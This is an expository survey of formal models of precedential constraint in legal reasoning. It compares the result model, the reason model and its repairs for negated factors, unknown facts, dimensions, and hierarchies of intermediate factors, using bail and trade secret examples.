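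The last part of the defence concerns other cases decided for the same reason. Suppose Precedent 3 is ({T, A, P}, {T}, release), in which the defendant had community ties and perfect attendance but no steady job. A judge who could reinterpret each precedent separately might say that Precedent 1 depended on {T, J} and Precedent 3 on {T, A}. Neither would then apply to {T, P}, so the court could order detention.

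Mullins considers a rule against such piecemeal changes, under which a court must reinterpret all related precedents in the same way. Two precedents are related if they share a reason and at least one factor against the winner. Precedents 1 and 3 share the reason {T} and the opposing factor P. The only release factor in both is T, so no larger reason fits both, and the court must release the defendant in {T, P}. As courts apply a reason to more varied facts, the related cases have fewer factors in common, and the reason becomes harder to narrow.

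He offers this definition of related cases mainly as an illustration and admits it is a weak test of similarity. He is also inclined to treat the rule as a matter of coherence rather than as legally binding. If it were binding, a court's reason would bind later courts beyond the facts on which courts had applied it, which conflicts with the idea that a precedent only requires later courts to accept that it was correct on its facts. A supreme court could give Precedents 1 and 3 different reasons to detain the defendant in {T, P}, but it would have trouble justifying the choice, and the decision would look opportunistic.

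This view accepts much of the result model. When a court can reinterpret a precedent, only facts and outcomes formally constrain the court. Beyond that, the stated reason matters only as far as other judges and lawyers expect a convincing explanation.

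## What it means for a factor to favour a side

Both models start from a list that assigns every factor to one side. In the bail example, a steady job (J) favours release and a second pending charge (V) favours detention. The models use this list in every comparison, so a mistake in it leads to wrong constraints even if judges follow their precedents. Saying that a steady job favours release also doesn't settle whether a job could ever help the case for detention, whether having no job counts for detention, or what a court should conclude when it does not know whether the defendant has a job.

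### Factors that change sides in combination

In the basic models, having a job can never count in favour of detention, whatever else is true of the defendant. An example by Prakken and Sartor shows how such an assumption can fail. Rain is a reason not to go jogging, and so is heat. But some runners find heat and rain together less unpleasant than either alone, and others may enjoy the combination so much that it becomes a reason to run. Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005) uses the example to show that several reasons for a conclusion can be weaker together than separately.

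A runner's past choices can be treated as precedents. Rain and heat are factors for staying at home, and two days without a run is a factor for running. On a cool, wet day, after two days without a run, the runner stays at home. The result model then forces the same choice on a hot, wet day after two days without a run, because that day has every factor for staying at home that the earlier day had, and no additional factor for running. The reason model also forces this choice, because rain was the only reason the runner could have given for staying at home on the earlier day. But a runner who likes warm rain would go out. Under both models, this would contradict the earlier choice, although the runner's preferences are the same on both days.

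That heat is a reason to stay at home does not imply that adding heat never weakens the case for staying at home. The models need the second claim, but they do not need factors to be independent in every sense, and trade secret law has examples of interactions they can handle. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), a plaintiff who disclosed information to outsiders can answer that the disclosures were restricted, and if the court finds this strong enough, it cancels the disclosures. The same paper discusses knockout factors, which settle an issue on their own. For example, if the plaintiff has waived confidentiality, the defendant wins the issue even if there was a formal non-disclosure agreement. In both examples the weight of one factor depends on another, but no factor changes sides, since a restriction never hurts the plaintiff and a waiver never hurts the defendant.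 The result model can therefore handle both, although it needs a precedent to establish that a waiver beats a non-disclosure agreement, which a lawyer could say without one.

Other combinations do change a factor's side. Prakken mentions two witnesses who make the same statement. The second witness normally strengthens the claim, but some groups are more likely to confirm each other's statements when these are false than when they are true. In a bail court, ties to the community (T) usually favour release because they give the defendant a reason to stay. If the second charge is for threatening a neighbour who is due to testify, the same ties keep the defendant close to the witness, and a judge might count them in favour of detention.

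In a note to *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, Horty and Bench-Capon answer the jogging example by saying that the two facts, hot and wet, give rise to three factors: hot, wet, and hot-and-wet. In their version heat favours jogging from the start, which removes most of the difficulty, since heat could then outweigh rain. But the reply also works for the original example. If hot-and-wet is a factor for running, the hot, wet day has a reason to run that the earlier day lacked, so the runner is free to run.

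The reply leaves the models unchanged but moves the problem into the list of factors. CATO's 26 factors form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three. Most of these probably need no factor of their own, but someone has to decide which do. Prakken raises a similar issue about writing a separate rule for each combination of reasons. A program could generate the rules, but the strength of each combination would have to be supplied separately, because it does not follow from the strength of its parts. He also thinks separate rules fit badly with the way people argue. If one of two witnesses proves unreliable, lawyers would normally attack that witness and drop the testimony rather than dispute the quality of the two testimonies as a pair.

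If the analyst misses a combination of factors, the models cannot detect the omission. The runner who goes out in warm rain would look exactly like one who had ignored an earlier choice. When two decisions conflict, a judge may have departed from precedent, or the list of factors may be too crude to describe what the judge saw.

### Whether a missing factor helps the other side

Under the reason model, Precedent 1 requires release for the defendant in {T, P}, who has community ties (T) and a conviction (P) but no job. A judge who prefers detention might argue that having no job is itself a reason to detain, since an unemployed person has less to lose by leaving town.

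We can add N, for "no job", to the factors for detention. The first defendant had a job, so N was not among the factors that the first judge outweighed. The new case becomes {T, P, N}, and the judge can order detention for the reason {N}. This gives {T} < {N}, which does not contradict the ranking {P} < {T} from Precedent 1, so the case is now open. With N added, Precedent 1 forces release in only four of the 32 original situations instead of eight. These are the same four as in the result model.

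The same thing happens to any precedent if every factor has a negative counterpart that favours the other side and is present exactly when the original factor is absent. Under the reason model, a precedent (*F*, *R*, *s*) forces *s* in a new case *G* if *R* ⊆ *G*ₛ and *G*ₒ ⊆ *F*ₒ.

1. The condition *G*ₒ ⊆ *F*ₒ now covers the negative factors too. Every *s*-factor that *G* lacks must therefore be one that *F* also lacked.
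2. It follows that *G* has every *s*-factor that *F* had, so *F*ₛ ⊆ *G*ₛ.
3. Together with *G*ₒ ⊆ *F*ₒ for the ordinary factors, this is the test of the result model. The court's reason, *R*, is part of *F*ₛ and adds nothing.

Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, shows that the reason and result models can be equivalent even in this simple setting. Taking away a defendant's job weakens the case for release, but under the reason model a court may depart from Precedent 1 only if the new case also contains something more in favour of detention. If every loss for one side is a gain for the other, any weakening of the winner's position allows the court to depart from the precedent, and the reason model is no stricter than the result model.

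Prakken had earlier examined the same question in his formal analysis of precedent and proved that adding negated factors changes nothing in the result model. A missing job already allows a court to distinguish Precedent 1, so listing it again as a factor for detention gives the court no more freedom. In the reason model, adding negated factors can only loosen the constraint, and his counterexample has the same structure as {T, P}.

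The reason model's strictness thus depends on how many factors have a negative counterpart. Prakken describes several ways to decide this. Aleven went through CATO's factors one by one, and Horty has suggested doing the same for the reason model. Rissland and Ashley set a stricter test, under which analysts may add a negated factor only if they can find a case where judges said that the absence of the original favours the other side. This stops analysts from inventing factors, but a judge's casual remark might be enough to pass the test. If a judge who detains a defendant in {P, V} mentions that the defendant also has no job, later judges could rely on that remark to detain the defendant in {T, P}, even though the earlier decision did not depend on it.

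Some facts can clearly favour one side when present and the other when absent. Broughton illustrates this with pairs of American decisions. The US Supreme Court found a discriminatory purpose in *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960) but none in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). In one New York tax case the defendants had sold their house, and in another the defendant had kept his condominium. In the trade secret case *Life Spine v. Aegis Spine* (2021), a federal appeals court noted that neither the plaintiff's patent nor its product displays had disclosed the secret to outsiders. CATO has a factor for disclosure to outsiders but none for the lack of it. A list that followed the judges' opinions more closely might therefore have more negative factors than CATO's, in which case the reason model would bind less.

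If the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, that is a reason to find that the defendant misused a trade secret. Prakken observes that the absence of a bribe need not favour either side. Broughton admits that this can seem paradoxical. Only one side can win a lawsuit, so if the absence of a bribe hurts the plaintiff's chances, it would seem to help the defendant's, and therefore to be a reason to decide for the defendant.

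Broughton separates the strength of a side's reasons from its chance of winning. In an invented set of ten lawsuits, four involve bribery and the plaintiff wins all four. The plaintiff also wins three of the other six. Someone who knows nothing about a particular suit would give the defendant a 30 per cent chance, and should raise this to 50 per cent on learning that there was no bribe. But in those six suits the court may have looked only at factors such as security measures and disclosures, without treating the absence of a bribe as a point for the defendant. Knowing there was no bribe still improves the forecast, because it rules out one way for the defendant to lose. Software trained to predict outcomes will pick up both reasons for a side and facts that only help predict the result, and a correlation in its data does not show which kind it has found.

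The answer seems right about bribery, but it is harder to apply to the defendant without a job, because people can lack a factor for different reasons. A defendant may lack a perfect attendance record (A) because they missed a hearing or because they have never had one. Someone with no steady job may be a student, a pensioner, or a person who was dismissed last week. A judge could reasonably count a missed hearing as a reason for detention while ignoring the absence of any earlier hearings. In that case, "missed a hearing" should be added to the list instead of the negation of A. This also limits the loss of constraint, since only defendants who missed a hearing would have a new factor against them.

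### Facts that nobody knows

The basic models treat any factor not on a defendant's list as absent, even if nobody has checked for it. Prakken notes that the result model cannot represent the difference between an absent factor and an unchecked one.

Van Woerkom therefore allows a factor to be present, absent or unknown, and calls a record that may contain unknown factors a partial fact situation. He changes the definition of the result model accordingly. A precedent for side *s* forces *s* in a new case if two conditions hold:

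- The court knows that the new case has every factor for *s* that the earlier court knew to be present.
- The court knows that the new case lacks every factor against *s* that the earlier court knew to be absent.

With complete records, this is the same as the original definition. When facts are missing, the two definitions differ in two situations. The table shows them for a precedent that ended in release, assuming the cases match in all other respects.

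| Second charge in the precedent | Second charge in the new case | Original version | Van Woerkom's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | unknown | forces release | leaves the case open |
| unknown | present | leaves the case open | forces release |

In the first row, the earlier judge knew that the defendant faced no second charge, which favoured release. The new court does not yet know whether its own defendant faces one, so the precedent should not bind it. In the second row, the earlier judge ordered release without knowing whether there was a second charge. Van Woerkom takes such a decision to mean that the known facts were enough, so the unknown ones cannot affect what the precedent requires. He used the original wording in earlier papers and replaced it for these reasons.

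He then proves that filling in the gaps and applying the original definition gives the same results. To test whether a case base forces *s*, one treats each unknown factor for *s* as absent and each unknown factor against *s* as present, so every gap in a new case counts against *s*. One must therefore fill in the same record twice, once for each side.

Suppose a defendant has community ties, a conviction, a second charge and no perfect attendance record, and the court does not know whether the defendant has a job. Precedent 2 ordered detention in {T, P, V}. When the prosecutor cites it, the court must assume that the defendant has a job. The defendant in Precedent 2 had none, so the precedent does not apply. When the defence cites Precedent 1, the court must assume that the defendant has no job, but the second charge would prevent that precedent from applying even if the defendant had one.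 The case is therefore open. If the court then learns that the defendant is unemployed, Precedent 2 requires detention. If it learns that the defendant has a job, the case stays open.

Reading gaps this way is the most cautious assumption for each side. Any other way of filling them would make the new case at least as strong for *s*, so a precedent that forces *s* under the cautious reading also forces it under every other reading. A court may therefore treat an outcome as forced exactly when learning the missing facts could not change that.

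This is hard to object to for new cases, but more open to question for gaps in precedents. Treating a precedent's unknown factors as unfavourable to its winner makes the precedent stronger, because the winner then appears to have won with less support and against more opposition. Van Woerkom gives an example in which this makes good sense. A judge may find that a lack of community ties and a history of missed hearings are enough to deny bail, and decide not to assess the risk of reoffending because it would make no difference to the decision.

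A judge who released a defendant because nobody had mentioned a second charge has decided nothing about second charges. Under van Woerkom's rule, this release would nevertheless bind a later judge whose defendant does face one. The rule therefore works well only if analysts have a good reason for marking a fact as unknown. If they use "unknown" for everything an opinion does not mention, precedents will bind much more than their judges intended.

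A court's silence about a fact can also be informative. Broughton gives the example of a contract dispute over an innocent misrepresentation where the court does not say whether the plaintiff relied on it. Later courts can probably assume that she did, because a court that found otherwise would almost certainly have said so. Broughton does not think one default has to cover all such cases. Depending on the context, it may be reasonable to infer from silence that a fact was present or that it was absent.

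Van Woerkom's treatment of gaps also gives another way to understand the reason model. Suppose the record of Precedent 1 leaves the defendant's job unknown. Since the job favours release and the judge ordered release, van Woerkom's rule treats it as absent, and the precedent becomes ({T, P}, release). The reason model produces the same precedent by deleting the job when the judge did not cite it. For later courts, a factor in the winner's favour therefore has the same effect whether the judge did not know about it or knew about it and did not rely on it.

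### Conflicts that wait for a new case

With complete records, two precedents can force opposite outcomes in a new case only if they already contradict each other. Van Woerkom shows that this no longer holds when records have gaps, using four abstract factors. In bail terms, his example involves two new precedents:

- In Precedent 4, the judge knows only that the defendant has community ties and a conviction, and orders release.
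- In Precedent 5, the judge knows only that the defendant has a steady job and a second charge, and orders detention.

Precedent 4 forces release in any case with community ties, and Precedent 5 forces detention in any case with a second charge. Neither precedent binds the other, because the judge in Precedent 4 did not know whether there was a second charge and the judge in Precedent 5 did not know whether there were community ties. But if the next defendant has both, the case base forces both release and detention. This happens in eight of the 32 possible situations.

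Van Woerkom calls a case base weakly consistent if it is consistent in the earlier sense, meaning that no precedent in it went against a forced outcome. It is strongly consistent if it does not force both outcomes in any possible situation, decided or not. Precedents 4 and 5 are weakly but not strongly consistent, which he describes as "an inconsistency waiting to happen". Strong consistency implies weak consistency.

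A court can still find the conflict in advance by resolving each gap in a precedent against the side that won. Precedent 4 becomes release in {T, P, V}, and Precedent 5 becomes detention in {T, J, A, V}. Precedent 4 then requires release in {T, J, A, V}, where the judge ordered detention, so an ordinary comparison of the two precedents reveals the conflict.

Whether the conflict is real depends on how one interprets the missing facts. If each missing fact is taken to favour the winner instead, Precedent 4 becomes release in {T, J, A, P} and Precedent 5 becomes detention in {J, P, V}. They no longer conflict anywhere, but each now forces an outcome in only two situations instead of 16. This reading is suitable if the judges never considered the missing facts, while van Woerkom's is suitable if they thought those facts unnecessary. He gives no example of such a hidden conflict in a real case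 base, and the datasets he analyses have complete records, so it is unknown how often these conflicts occur in practice.

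## Factors that come in degrees

Even a complete record can leave out much of what a judge knew, because it lists each factor only as present or absent. In the bail example, P is present whether the defendant has one conviction or fifteen. Suppose the defendant in Precedent 1 had one. Both models would still require release for a defendant with fifteen if the other factors matched, and no judge could distinguish the precedent by pointing to the difference, because the record does not contain the number of convictions.

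Analysts could add a factor such as "more than five convictions", but they would have to choose the cut-off before any court had set one. Many features do not need this much detail. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note in *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases* that only the two extreme points mattered for ten of HYPO's thirteen dimensions, and that it may matter only whether a person is over or under 18, not their exact age. Length of residence and number of convictions are harder to reduce to yes-or-no factors.

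### Dimensions and their direction

A dimension is a feature with ordered values. The notation *v* ≤ₛ *w* means that value *w* is at least as good for side *s* as value *v*. The order for the other side, *o*, is the reverse, so *v* ≤ₛ *w* exactly when *w* ≤ₒ *v*. For example, more years of residence are better for release, and more convictions are better for detention. The values need not be numbers. In Prakken's simplified version of HYPO's dimension for security measures, the values run from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and limits on visitors, to limits on the company's own employees.

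A dimension gives less information than a factor does about which side a fact favours. A steady job favours release, but the order on residence shows only that seven years is better for release than six, not whether seven years is a reason to release someone or to detain them.

A fact situation now assigns one value to each dimension. In Precedent 6, the defendant had lived in the town for ten years and had two convictions. The judge ordered release, reasoning that at least five years of residence was enough to outweigh the convictions.

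The result model carries over easily. A precedent with facts *F*, won by side *s*, forces *s* in a new case *G* if

*F*(*d*) ≤ₛ *G*(*d*) for every dimension *d*,

where *F*(*d*) is the value of dimension *d* in *F*. The new case must be at least as good for the winner on every dimension. Precedent 6 gives these results:

| Years of residence | Convictions | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | release forced |
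| 10 | 2 | release forced |
| 7 | 2 | open |
| 30 | 3 | open |

The last defendant has lived in the town three times as long as the one in Precedent 6, but the model has no rate at which years of residence could make up for a third conviction. The comparison is also very sensitive to small differences, so a defendant with two convictions who arrived nine years and eleven months ago falls outside the precedent. Prakken proves that when every dimension has only two values, the test gives the same results as the test for factors, so these extra ways to distinguish come from dimensions with more than two values.

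### Why the reason model collapses

The reason model should avoid this sensitivity, because the judge in Precedent 6 said that five years was enough. In the version of the model with dimensions, a reason consists of thresholds, which Horty calls magnitude factors. For example, "at least five years of residence" is a threshold for release, and "at most seven years" is one for detention. A reason may omit dimensions, and its thresholds may be less favourable to the winner than the actual values, as five years is less favourable than ten.

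The ranking works as before, so Precedent 6 ranks "at least five years" above "at least two convictions" and "at most ten years", which were both true of its facts.

Under the model, a court can order detention for the defendant with seven years of residence and two convictions, even though the judge's reason for release in Precedent 6 also holds for this defendant, who has no more convictions than the first one. The court can give as its reason that the residence is *at most seven years*. That reason did not hold in Precedent 6, where the defendant had ten years of residence, so the first judge never ranked it below anything. The new decision therefore contradicts nothing in the case base.

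A court can do this whenever the result model leaves a case open:

1. Suppose the result model does not force *s* in *G*. Then for every precedent that *s* won, there is at least one dimension on which *G* is worse for *s*.
2. For each of those precedents, the court picks such a dimension and takes *G*'s own value as a threshold for the other side. It combines these thresholds into one reason.
3. This reason holds in *G*, but it fails in every precedent that *s* won, because each of them is better for *s* on the dimension picked for it. None of these precedents ranks the reason below its own, so the court may decide against *s*.

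The reason model thus forces no decision that the result model does not also force. Horty, who discovered this, says that the two models coincide, and later writers call it a collapse. Broughton explains the collapse by comparing it to the effect of adding a negative counterpart to every factor, since on a dimension any loss for one side is a gain for the other.

The collapse can occur even without numbers. Horty shows how to rewrite ordinary factors as two dimensions, one for each side, whose values are sets of factors. In Precedent 1 the value on the release dimension is {T, J}. The reason model for factors requires release in {T, P}, but after the rewriting a court can order detention on the ground that the factors for release are no more than {T}. The court then uses the defendant's community ties as part of a reason for detention, which the factor model does not allow.

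### Restricting the reasons a court may give

Horty proposed two restrictions in 2019, either of which blocks this move. One requires a new rule to be separated from any earlier rule that applies to the new case and supports the opposite outcome, so the two rules cannot address the same dimension. Because the rule in Precedent 6 is about residence, a court that wants to detain the defendant with seven years of residence cannot mention residence in its rule. It could cite only the two convictions, which Precedent 6 already ranks below five years of residence, and must order release.

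If the defendant has a third conviction, the court may order detention, but it may give only the convictions as its reason. A judge might think that three convictions justify detaining someone who has lived in the town for seven years but not someone who has lived there for thirty. Separation prevents the judge from giving that reason and allows only a broader one than the judge intends.

Horty's other restriction requires the court's rule to be acceptable, but leaves open what "acceptable" means. One option is to allow only salient values as thresholds. If these are five, ten and fifteen years, a court cannot use "at most seven years" as a reason. It can use "at most ten years", but that was also true in Precedent 6, so the court must order release. If the defendant in Precedent 6 had lived in the town for eleven years, "at most ten years" would have been a new reason and the court could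 have ordered detention.

The result then depends on which values are listed as salient. Horty's main example, from Prakken and Sartor, concerns whether a person who works abroad has changed fiscal domicile, the country that taxes their income. In one version, a court accepts the change for someone who spent 30 months abroad, because 12 months are enough. The court then refuses the change for a taxpayer who spent 15 months abroad, because this is at most 24 months. A rule about salient values would probably permit the second decision because two years is a natural cut-off, although 15 months is more than the 12 that the first court required. Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, observes that the modifications Horty suggested in 2017 all permitted the second decision.

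Both restrictions give the same results as the original reason model when the dimensions are just factors rewritten as dimensions. When factors truly come in degrees, neither restriction helps a judge much in deciding which thresholds are reasonable.

### Switching points

Adam Rigoni objected to the collapse and to letting the second court disregard the threshold the first had announced. In 2018 he proposed that each dimension have a switching point, a value or range of values where it stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. Each value on either side of that point then works like a factor that always favours the same side.

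Suppose that five or more years of residence favour release, two or fewer favour detention, and anything in between favours neither, while any conviction favours detention. Seven years is a factor for release, so a court cannot cite it for detention. The two convictions are no worse than in Precedent 6, so the court must order release. With three convictions it could order detention and also cite any other value that favours detention.

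The precedents limit where the switching point can be. As Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain, if a court has held that 12 months abroad are enough, then on Rigoni's view the switching point cannot require a longer absence. An analyst who placed the switching point for residence at eight years would have to treat the reason in Precedent 6 as a mistake.

Prakken, who fully formalised Rigoni's proposal, doubts that analysts can usually supply switching points. For a case with 30 months abroad and 60 per cent of income earned there, he asks whether both values favour a change of domicile or only one does, and if only one, which. The answer often depends on the rest of the case. Rissland and Ashley had argued that the judge, not the system's builder, should decide this.

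### Comparing only what the court mentioned

Prakken's alternative needs only the order of the values, which is usually obvious. A precedent forces its outcome if, on every dimension in the court's reason, the new case is at least as good for the winning side as the court's threshold. The reason in Precedent 6 includes only residence, and the new case's seven years exceed the threshold of five, so the court must order release.

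The number of convictions plays no part in this comparison, so a defendant with seven years of residence and twenty convictions must also go free. Prakken requires each new decision to keep the case base consistent, meaning that the case base must not force both outcomes in any situation. After Precedent 6, a judge therefore cannot make "at least three convictions" a sufficient reason to detain even someone who moved to the town last month, because a later defendant might have three convictions and seven years of residence. Any reason for detention has to include a residence of less than five years, which makes the reason in Precedent 6 a strict rule about residence.

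Prakken recognises that this may be too rigid and considers letting courts distinguish a precedent by dimensions that its reason leaves out. If any value on such a dimension counts as an exception, a court could refuse to follow Precedent 6 because the new defendant has *fewer* convictions. If only worse values count, the precedent in effect has a threshold for every dimension, here at least five years and at most two convictions. Prakken calls this a complete rule and defines a separate model for it. The complete rule gives sensible results in the bail example, since it requires release for seven years and two convictions but not for seven years and three convictions.

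### Ranking a reason above its reverse

Horty returned to the problem in 2021 and changed the ranking. A judge who treats having lived in a town for "at least five years" as a reason for release presumably thinks that five years counts more towards release than towards detention. The decision should therefore rank "at least five years" above "at most five years" as a reason for detention, and also above "at most seven years", which is a weaker reason for detention than "at most five years".

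In Horty's new definition, a precedent with reason *R* gives *U* < *V* if *V* is at least as demanding as *R* and one of these holds:

- *U* held in the facts of the precedent.
- The reverse of *R*, with the same thresholds but supporting the other side, implies *U*.

This rules out detention for the reason "at most seven years". But Chroust's analysis shows that a court can still order detention because the defendant has lived in the town for at most seven years *and* has at least two convictions. This combined reason did not hold in Precedent 6, where the defendant had lived in the town for ten years. The reverse of the judge's reason, "at most five years", does not imply it either, because it implies nothing about convictions. Precedent 6 ranks the judge's reason above each half of the combined reason but not above the two together, so the case remains open.

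In general, if the court's reason leaves out even one dimension, the precedent forces only what it would force in the result model. If the reason covers all of them, it has its full effect. So if the judge in Precedent 6 had asked for at least five years *and* at most two convictions, the precedent would force release for the defendant with seven years. A more demanding reason would bind more cases, whereas with factors, a precedent binds more cases when the court cites fewer of them. Chroust shows that making a reason more demanding can make a consistent case base inconsistent.

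An example by Henri Thölke, which Chroust discusses, shows how odd the results can be. An animal shelter approves a dog adoption by someone who earns 1,200 dollars a month and has never had a pet, because an income of at least 1,000 dollars is enough. The next applicant earns 1,100 dollars and has kept a fish, which counts in their favour. The shelter can still refuse, on the ground that the applicant earns at most 1,150 dollars and has no more experience than someone who has kept a cat.

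### The reduction model

Chroust's thesis, which the logician Agata Ciabattoni supervised, sets out another solution, the reduction model. A reduction model is also the subject of a later conference paper, Ciabattoni's *A Reduction Model for Dimensions and Incomplete Facts* (2026). The model in the thesis translates each precedent and then applies the ordinary result model:

1. On every dimension that the court's reason mentions, replace the actual value with the court's threshold.
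2. On every other dimension, keep the actual value.

Precedent 6 translates into a decision to release a defendant with five years of residence and two convictions. The defendant with seven years and two convictions is at least as good on both dimensions, so the court must order release. If the defendant has a third conviction, the court may decide either way, and a judge who orders detention may mention the length of residence as well as the convictions. Chroust proves that the reduction model forces every outcome that Horty's 2021 version forces, and that a court can always make a reason more demanding without causing an inconsistency. The translated precedent works like one of Prakken's complete rules, but the court does not have to state a threshold for every dimension.

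The table shows how the models treat two defendants with seven years of residence if Precedent 6 is the only precedent. For every model, an analyst must supply the facts and the order of the values, and for every model except the result model, the court's reason. The last column lists what else the analyst must supply.

| Model | 2 convictions | 3 convictions | Further information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
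| Result model | open | open | none |
| Reason model, unrepaired | open | open | none |
| Separated rules | release | open | none |
| Acceptable rules, seven years not salient | release | open | a list of acceptable thresholds |
| Switching points | release | open | the side that each value favours |
| Prakken's alternative | release | release | none |
| Horty's 2021 ranking | open | open | none |
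| Reduction model | release | open | none |

The reduction model does well here, but it shares a weakness with all the models that accept the court's threshold as stated. The judge in Precedent 6 ruled on a defendant with ten years of residence and never had to decide about anyone with six. In an example from Horty, a speaker says that the basketball player Kobe Bryant, at 1.98 metres, is tall because anyone over 1.80 is tall. On meeting Isiah Thomas, who is 1.85, the speaker may feel that Thomas is not tall. The reduction model does not allow that judgment. Chroust replies that the speaker has changed their mind, and that a model of consistency should register the change. This reply works for a single speaker, but not for a later judge who never accepted the threshold and so has not changed their mind.

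The reduction also causes a problem when the facts include yes-or-no features. It keeps the actual value of every dimension the court did not mention, even if that value helped the winner. If having a steady job is a dimension with two values, the translated Precedent 1 still contains the job, and a court may again detain the defendant in {T, P}. The reason model for factors forbids this, because the judge in Precedent 1 did not rely on the job. One could avoid the problem by keeping the job as a factor and translating it by the older method, which deletes it. Prakken has a separate reason for treating yes-or-no features differently from those that come in degrees, because the order on a two-valued dimension cannot show whether the absence of a bribe favors the defendant or is neutral.

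### Trade-offs between dimensions

Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant needs four years of residence for every conviction to be released. This judge would release the defendant with ten years and two convictions, because two convictions require only eight years. Among defendants with seven years of residence, the judge would release someone with one conviction and detain someone with two. Seven years of residence therefore favours neither side by itself, and no switching point on the residence dimension can represent the judge's view.

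Bench-Capon and Atkinson object that Horty and Rigoni both at some point turn the values into reasons for one side, losing the amounts that a court would need to weigh one dimension against another. In the tax example, a longer stay abroad might make up for a smaller share of foreign income. They suggest plotting possible cases by absence and income and drawing a line through them. In their illustration, nobody changes domicile with an absence of less than 12 months or with less than a quarter of their income from abroad. Between 12 and 18 months, each further month allows a much larger share of income from home, and between 18 and 30 months the increase per month is smaller. The slope of the line is the rate of exchange between the two dimensions, and it can vary along the line.

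For them, the line also represents a balance between two purposes of the law. Absence matters because people's tax status should be stable, and the share of foreign income matters because the country where the work is done should receive its share of tax. To avoid drawing lines in thirteen dimensions, they propose dividing a case into a tree of smaller questions, each comparing at most two dimensions.

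They even allow a line to bend back once, so that beyond some point a longer absence would require a larger share of foreign income, although they think this unlikely for tax. Such a line would conflict with the definition of a dimension, under which a longer absence can never weaken the case for a change.

Prakken answers that models of constraint only determine which outcomes past cases force, and that courts balance dimensions in the cases that remain open. This is a good defence of the result model, which allows all the decisions of the judge who requires four years per conviction, but it is less convincing for his own alternative. Under that model, once a court has given five years of residence as its only reason, no later court can weigh the convictions in a case with a longer residence.

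Judges can avoid part of the problem by stating their reasons precisely. The judge in the example should say that eight years are enough for someone with two convictions, rather than that five years are enough. In the reduction model, this precedent would force release at eight years and leave the outcome at seven years open. Each decision fixes one point on the judge's line, and a series of them approximates the line without anyone having to state its formula.

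In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023) now think that dimensions should not appear in a court's reasons at all. In their account, a court first uses dimensions to decide which factors are present, and precedent then works on the factors alone. A factor can depend on two dimensions at once, such as "sufficient percentage given absence" in the tax example, which covers an area of the space instead of a range on one axis. Past cases show parts of the space where the factor applies and parts where it does not, and lawyers argue about what lies between. In a bail case, the factor might be "residence long enough given the convictions".

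One argument for ignoring differences of degree is that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In CATO, a hundred disclosures of a secret are no worse for the plaintiff than a dozen, and only disclosure to the public at large counts as a further factor. Yet in HYPO's treatment of the Crown dispute, the difference between a handful of disclosures and a hundred was the plaintiff's best ground for distinguishing *Midland-Ross*, so what counts as a trifle is open to argument.

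This approach leaves the original reason model unchanged and reflects the fact that many precedents concern whether a factor applies, not how factors compare. But courts also follow precedents when they decide whether a factor applies. Under Precedent 6, ten years is long enough for someone with two convictions. Whether seven years is long enough still depends on whether the judge's remark about five years binds later courts.

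## Intermediate conclusions between facts and outcome

Courts often take several steps to reach a bail decision, one of which may be deciding whether the defendant has lived in a town long enough. A judge may also conclude from a defendant's record that they are likely to reoffend, then weigh this against their ties to the community. "Likely to reoffend" is an intermediate factor, a conclusion that a court draws from basic factors and that in turn bears on the outcome. The result and reason models leave out intermediate factors, so they miss some of the constraint that past decisions create.

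### CATO's hierarchy

Each link in CATO's hierarchy connects a factor to a more abstract one, which it either supports or counts against. In the part reproduced in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023), security measures (F6) support the conclusion that the plaintiff made efforts to keep the information secret (F102). F102 supports the conclusion that the information is a trade secret (F101), while the fact that others know the information or can obtain it (F105) counts against F101. F101 is one of the broad questions at the top of the hierarchy, which are called issues.

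CATO's designers wanted students to learn how to answer a distinction. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent tried to keep the information secret, and the plaintiff in a new case did not. The defendant will point to this difference. If the new plaintiff's information was valuable, and the courts in both cases concluded that the information was a trade secret, the plaintiff can reply that the courts' different grounds for this conclusion no longer matter.

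A flat list of factors cannot represent this reply. It also lets courts distinguish precedents on irrelevant grounds. For example, a court could depart from a precedent about whether information was valuable because the new defendant had not signed a confidentiality agreement, even though the agreement concerns a different issue. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, therefore apply precedents to each issue separately. The answers to the issues then determine the outcome by ordinary logic.

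### Two precedents that bind together

In the bail example, let L stand for "likely to reoffend". The hierarchy has two levels:

- A previous conviction (P) and a second charge (V) support L, and a steady job (J) counts against it.
- Community ties (T) and perfect attendance (A) support release, and L counts against it.

Suppose the case base contains only two decisions. In Precedent 2, the facts were {T, P, V} and the judge detained the defendant. We now add that the judge found this defendant likely to reoffend. In Precedent 7, the facts were {J, A, P, V}. The judge found this defendant likely to reoffend despite the job, but ordered release because of the attendance record.

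The next defendant is in {T, J, P, V}. On a flat list, neither precedent applies. As before, the job distinguishes the case from Precedent 2, and the lack of a perfect attendance record distinguishes it from Precedent 7. With the hierarchy, the two precedents together require detention:

1. The new defendant has a conviction and a second charge, like the one in Precedent 7. The job does not distinguish the cases, because the defendant in Precedent 7 also had one. The court must therefore find the new defendant likely to reoffend.
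2. The new defendant is now likely to reoffend, has community ties and lacks a perfect attendance record, like the defendant in Precedent 2. The court must order detention.

The hierarchy makes this possible because the job affects bail only through the risk of reoffending. Once a court has found that the risk exists despite the job, the job cannot count for release a second time. The two precedents force an outcome in 10 of the 32 possible situations with the flat list and in 20 with the hierarchy.

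### What counts as a precedent for a step

The model of van Woerkom and colleagues extends the result model. In the version in van Woerkom's thesis, a case base forces a conclusion *p* in a new case if the court has already reached *p* there, or if the court in some precedent reached *p* and two conditions hold:

- The new case has every factor that directly supports *p* and was present in the precedent, or the case base forces that factor.
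- The new case lacks every factor that directly counts against *p* and was absent in the precedent, or the case base forces its absence.

A mirror-image rule covers the conclusion that *p* does not apply. If a factor in these conditions is itself intermediate, the same test applies to it, possibly with another precedent. The process ends at the basic factors, which come from the facts and which no precedent can force.

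In this model, any case in which a court decided whether an intermediate factor applies is a precedent for that step, regardless of the final outcome or the court's reason for the finding. Precedent 7 can therefore help to force detention even though its own defendant went free.

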